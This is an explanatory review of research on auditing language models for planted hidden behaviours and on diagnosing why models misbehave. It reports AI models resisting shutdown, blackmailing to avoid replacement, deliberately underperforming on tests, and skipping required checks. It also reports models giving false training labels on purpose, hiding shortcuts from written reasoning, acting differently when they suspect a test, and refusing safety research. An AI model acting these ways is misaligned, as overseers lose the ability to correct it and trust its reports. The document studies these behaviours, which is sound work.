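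*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) compares weights instead of activations and keeps only the main direction in which training changed them. On AuditBench, this method worked much better than earlier methods for document-trained models, but hardly at all for conversation-trained ones. Another method in the paper exaggerates differences between two models' word predictions. It did about as well, and it can use a safety-prompted model for comparison if the original model isn't available.

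Auditors can also test for a suspected behaviour by training the model to show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this by retraining between 3% and 25% of the model's parameters, and the behaviour comes out more strongly in models that already had it. This doesn't require a copy of the model from before the behaviour was planted, but the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour first.

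### How realistic the tests are

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same three behaviours in 61 small models by different training methods. They matched the models within each group for how often they showed the behaviour, but it was still far easier to find in some models than in others. Planting a behaviour as part of a model's normal training often made it harder to find, as did training a new model on the answers of one that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41% of the time in the original models but only 16% of the time in the models trained on their answers.

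Mixing in unrelated data hid the behaviour less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, the behaviour was harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can also damage a model. Some published models learned to answer "yes" or "no" about whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. When an auditor asked one of them to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. In another set of models, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with one common tool. Success rates on planted models could therefore overstate or understate success on real ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with ones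 that arise naturally.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor caught all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and a model that concealed its aims could be much harder to catch.

### Goals, beliefs and habits

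Finding what researchers planted is not always the same as finding a goal:

| Planted case | What auditors or their tools found | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting reward models | Hidden objective (human teams) | Goal, inferred partly from training data |
| | Knowledge that its behaviour exploits graders (autoencoder) | Belief |
| | 16 separate biases (introspection adapter) | Habits |
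| Taboo | The secret word | Belief |
| False facts about cakes | The topic, and sometimes the facts | Belief |
| Risky financial advice | The subject of the advice | Topic of a habit |
| Loving cats | A liking for cats | Preference, possibly only a habit of mentioning them |
| Mentioning submarines in military contexts | The tendency to mention them | Habit |
| Sabotaging Anthropic | Acts of sabotage | Goal or habit |

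Szablewski and colleagues define each of their planted behaviours, including the submarines, as a trigger and a reaction, which is also a fair definition of a habit. Most of the AuditBench behaviours fit this definition too, such as flattering users or becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Scepticism about AI regulation could reflect a belief that regulation works badly, a wish to prevent it, or a habit of raising objections.

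The document-trained models' behaviour may depend on a belief about a character. Their training documents described how PRISM-4 behaves, and their instructions then identified them as PRISM-4. A model that plays whatever part it is given could act on that description without having a lasting goal of its own.

A few AuditBench descriptions mention goals. One model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it and steers conversations towards emotional connection. An auditor could succeed by describing the steering, whether or not the model wanted the attachment. To test whether it did, researchers could tell the model that a particular user becomes attached only to assistants who are brief and businesslike. If the model wanted attachment and believed this, it should become brief, whereas a model with only a habit of being warm would probably carry on as before.

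## Investigating misbehaviour: mistaken belief or unwanted goal

Researchers running an auditing game know which tendency they planted, but when a model misbehaves in ordinary use, investigators have to infer the cause from what it did, with no known answer to check against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a rational agent as a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing two is often enough to predict the third.

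An animal's actions usually tell us something about its beliefs because we can guess what it wants. For a dog, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable first guesses. For a language model we have only the actions, since researchers disagree about what drives it has, if any, and its beliefs depend on context far more than an animal's do. Many pairs of beliefs and goals therefore fit the same act, as in the theorems about inferring goals from behaviour.

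It can be hard to tell why even the dog acts as it does. Suppose it whines at the door, its owner lets it out to relieve itself, and it runs off to play. It may have whined to make the owner believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. A dog that was relying on the owner's belief should give up or try something else, while a dog whining out of habit would continue. They call persistent whining only suggestive evidence of a habit. A dog might also persist because it hadn't noticed the scepticism.

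Investigators can test a model in the same way, and they can repeat the test a thousand times with one detail changed, but it is hard to know what the change did. A new sentence in the prompt might alter the model's beliefs, lead it to play a part, or give it a reason to mislead, and Smith and colleagues find these hard to tell apart. We often catch human liars by comparing what they say with what they do, but a chatbot only produces text. An agent that can edit files or send messages also takes actions, which investigators can compare with what it says.

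### Changing one thing at a time

Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call this kind of investigation model forensics. They count a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it was going against what the user wanted and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if it didn't realize it was causing harm. Their paper, first titled *Model Incrimination*, relies on the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The procedure is roughly this:

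1. Read the model's reasoning in many runs and list possible explanations for what it did.
2. Work out what each explanation predicts for a slightly different situation.
3. Change the relevant feature of the situation and leave the rest alone.
4. Run both versions many times and compare how often the model misbehaves.

In one case, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, seemed to be failing a test on purpose. Before answering some arithmetic questions, it read a document saying that models scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning" instead of being deployed. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. It looked as if R1 wanted to protect itself.

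R1's reasoning suggested a different explanation. In the prompt, the testers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often concluded from this that they wanted a low score. When the researchers rewrote the materials to make the testers' wishes clearer, the rate of low scores fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in another, close to R1's error rate when it had a reason to do well. The same changes reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. A false belief about the testers' wishes explains these results well. But the rewrites also made the consequences of a high score less prominent, so they may have changed more than that one belief.

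### A model that cut corners

In another case, the investigators concluded that a model misbehaved because of its motivation. They asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save its work. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix all the errors or go against its instructions by saving its work without fixing them. It went against its instructions in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

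The researchers tested three explanations:

| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it takes the shortcut less often | It did |
| Kimi thinks it shouldn't fix the errors | Asked about the same situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knows the user would disapprove | After a shortcut, it more often chooses a narrow review that would miss what it did | It didn't |

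The first test resembles outcome devaluation, except that the researchers changed the effort an action took instead of the value of its result. Suppose following the instructions is worth 10 to an agent and the effort of each repair subtracts 0.1. The agent will make 50 repairs, which subtract 5, but not 150, which would subtract 15. If these values vary a little from run to run, shortcuts will become steadily more common as the number of errors increases.

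A belief that a small job shouldn't turn into a large clean-up would produce the same pattern. The second test counts against this explanation, since Kimi never advised anyone else to leave the errors alone. Singh and colleagues conclude that Kimi was lazy, and *Model Incrimination* describes this as a legitimate disposition towards actions that take less effort.

The third test was meant to determine whether Kimi knew it was doing wrong. Its failure to hide the shortcut is weak evidence that it didn't know. Kimi might have suspected that the choice of review was a test, or not have understood that a narrow review would protect it. Or it might have known the user would object but still been unwilling to hide the shortcut, like an employee who leaves early but wouldn't lie about it. The researchers found no substantial evidence of misalignment but say they could easily be wrong.

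Their definition of misalignment requires the model to know that it is going against the user's wishes, so a model can have an unwanted goal without being misaligned in their sense. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is harsher on current models, arguing that they tend to seek the appearance of success, mainly because training rewards the wrong things on tasks that are hard to check, and that training a model's character has not solved this in practice. If graders often miss a skipped step, training will reward skipping it, whether or not the model has any false beliefs. Clearer instructions might prevent a particular shortcut, but they wouldn't fix the training that encouraged shortcuts.

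### Why models resist being shut down

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies whether people can keep control of AI. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had a simple task, and a shutdown mechanism could stop it before it finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

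The models differed greatly, and both the wording and the position of the instruction mattered. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, because developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, investigated an earlier version of the experiment. The user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work through some maths problems, and partway through, a notice said that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers varied the instructions and the timing, with 1,000 runs for each version:

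| Version | Gemini accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate acceptance of shutdown as a failure, including trying to hand in answers early, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's 7% therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The results of 100% are easier to interpret, because 1,000 runs without a failure would have been unlikely if Gemini's true failure rate had been above about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown when the instructions were clear.

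Three explanations for the original resistance make different predictions:

| What drives the resistance | Shutdown after the task | Shutdown clearly comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to survive above all else | Resists | Resists |
| A wish to finish the task above all else | Accepts | Resists |
| Doubt about which instruction matters more | Accepts | Accepts |

Gemini's behaviour and much of its reasoning fit the third row. When it didn't comply, it would write that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 33% of the failures without an instruction about shutdown, and 89% of the smaller number of failures with one, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. But Gemini might also have a weak wish to survive that gives way to a stronger wish to follow instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this possibility and say that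 their experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure such a wish.

One of Palisade's researchers replied that Palisade had never claimed to find a survival drive. Palisade and DeepMind both think that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks. They disagree more about whether clear instructions are enough to stop it. Palisade tried the wording that had worked for DeepMind and found that it didn't eliminate resistance in every model. DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions on Gemini and found them less effective than its own. In February 2026, Palisade reported that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced but didn't eliminate resistance in simulated trials of a robot controlled by a language model.

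The two groups' results are compatible if different models resist for different reasons. Doubt about priorities explains Gemini's resistance in DeepMind's version well. It is less convincing for a model that interferes in 97% of trials after being explicitly told not to, and the second row of the table may fit that model better. But the instruction might have left it unclear what the model should do about the unfinished task.

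People also disagreed about whether the explanation matters much for safety. One critic of DeepMind's reading said that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is doing exactly what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. A defender answered that if the goal comes from the prompt, another line in the prompt can limit it, whereas a goal that the model carried from one situation to the next would be much more dangerous. The critic replied that a model needs no lasting goal to avoid shutdown, because if shutdown gets in the way of almost any task, the model could work this out afresh each time.

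Their disagreement depends partly on how general an instruction can be. Telling a model to put shutdown first addresses its resistance to shutdown, but developers can't list every other harmful subgoal. The critic predicted that a broad instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the resistance. The defender agreed, but thought this was because the situation was so strange that the model couldn't tell what the user intended. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the broad instruction in an ordinary setting where the user's intent is obvious.

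### Blackmail and missed opportunities

In another widely discussed test, models that faced deletion or replacement blackmailed someone to prevent it. Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction from the prompt. That instruction had told the model to analyse its situation and what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

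Most of the blackmail therefore depended on that instruction, which might have made the model notice a threat to a goal it already had, or might have sounded like a request to protect its goals. The remaining 18% needs some other explanation. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had almost no effect on how often it went on to blackmail, so a motive that appears in the reasoning need not be what produced the action.

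A model might also refrain from blackmail only because it hasn't realized that blackmail is possible. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) checks for this with three versions of a test, all with the same goal and the same mailbox. In the first, a note points out the harmful action. The second has no note, so the model has to work out the action from facts in its messages. In the third, the messages are unopened, so it has to find the facts too. If a model does harm only in the first version, its good behaviour in the other two is probably due to what it failed to notice, and is weak evidence of what it wants.

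### A false label given knowingly

Some misbehaviour is hard to explain as confusion. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, had models grade records of another model's behaviour. In every record, the other model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because complying would have helped with mass surveillance. The graders had to say only whether that model had followed its operator's instructions, so the right label was always "non-compliant".

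The researchers then varied one sentence, which described how the developer would use the labels. In one version, training would discourage whatever the grader labelled non-compliant, so an accurate label would make future models less likely to refuse such requests. In this version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. In the other version, training would discourage whatever the grader labelled compliant, and the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%.

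A grader that had only misread the records should have made the same mistake in both versions. The written reasoning also suggests that the consequences affected the choice of label. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT", then chose the other label because of what the accurate one would teach future models.

Confusion explains some of the errors. When the researchers left out the sentence about consequences, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time. Graders sometimes argued that a refusal counted as compliance with some higher instruction. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview's errors in the first version fell to 6.7%, but it gave no usable label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it declined to choose.

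Lynch and colleagues also tried the original definition with an explicit option to decline. The Claude models usually declined, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 26.7% of the time. When the consequences were reversed, no Claude model did so more than 3.3% of the time. So these models gave false labels even though they could have declined openly, and they did so mainly when it would protect future refusals.

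This is good evidence of a goal. Developers generally want models to object to mass surveillance, but they don't want a model to act on that objection by secretly giving false data to the people who train it. A belief about the situation also influenced some graders, which wrote that the whole exercise was an attack on their training. Four models from other developers gave wrong labels only 1% to 14% of the time. But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care about, so this doesn't show that the other models would be more honest about matters they cared about.

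### How far to trust written reasoning

Investigators would have struggled to guess some of these explanations without access to the models' reasoning. In another case, researchers planted false and damaging claims about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model made up different results. This looked like a lie to protect the company. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the claims for an attempt to hijack it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts.

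Smith and colleagues argued that models in late 2025 could rarely carry out a complicated deceptive plan without writing it down first, so their written reasoning is most informative about actions that need a lot of planning. It may be less informative about an action that a model can choose in one step, and later models may be able to plan more without writing.

The reason a model gives most often can also differ from the one that most affects its behaviour. Singh and colleagues asked another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. In the company's files, the model found that the main client was using the product to watch an ethnic minority, and in 65% of runs it disclosed this in the email. It gave many reasons at once. Removing the ethical content from the files had the largest effect of any single change, cutting the rate to 35%, although ethics wasn't the reason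 the model mentioned most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several concerns together.

They also changed who would receive the email. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs, to a reporter in 29%, to a regulator in 23% and to landlords in 11%. If its aim had been to tell whoever could stop the abuse, it should have told the regulator much more often. Its aim seems to have included protecting people with money at stake, which would have been hard to learn from the reasoning alone.

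*Would this change your answer?* reports many cases in which a model's written reasoning didn't make the cause of its behaviour easy to predict, and some in which the reasoning was misleading. Its method is to edit the prompt and check whether the behaviour changes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The original names had apparently misled it about what the code did.

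Tools that read activations don't yet offer a substitute. In the paper's tests, an AI agent received a record of a model's behaviour and predicted whether a particular edit would change it. Three such tools, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, did not improve the agent's predictions. Their descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

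Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Once training has penalized a model for mentioning a behaviour, the absence of any mention is poor evidence that the model didn't do it. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

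### When a model suspects a test

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well in order to pass, so investigators may miss a bad goal. It may also do something alarming because it thinks the exercise calls for it, and investigators may then see a bad goal that isn't there. Lindner and colleagues found this second pattern in some Gemini models, which recognized what misbehaviour a test was looking for and deliberately produced it.

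Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment that changed this belief by suppressing the internal representations Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognize a test. The model's rate of blackmail rose from zero to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognizing the test, although altering a model's activations can have side effects.

Counting how often models mention a test is easier but less informative. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, that difference means little, and a model can recognize a test without writing so. Singh and colleagues add that a model can notice that a setting is artificial without knowing what the testers are looking for. Only knowing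 what they are looking for would tell it how to pass. Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that the investor email might be a simulation, but it behaved almost the same when it didn't.

More realistic tests help up to a point. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation of a coding agent at an AI company and used it to test three Claude models. When AISI ran tasks from its own everyday work through the simulation, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the results from records of real use. But when asked, they could still identify the alignment tests from the tasks themselves.

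None of the three models sabotaged safety research in these tests. AISI notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, which the tests might not catch. Two of the models often refused to help with certain safety research, including work that they said involved their own training. This could suggest that they wanted to protect themselves from change. Anthropic later investigated similar refusals by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have taken the requests for attempts to trick it into misbehaving. If so, the refusals came from a false belief about the people asking, and better evidence that the research is genuine should reduce them.
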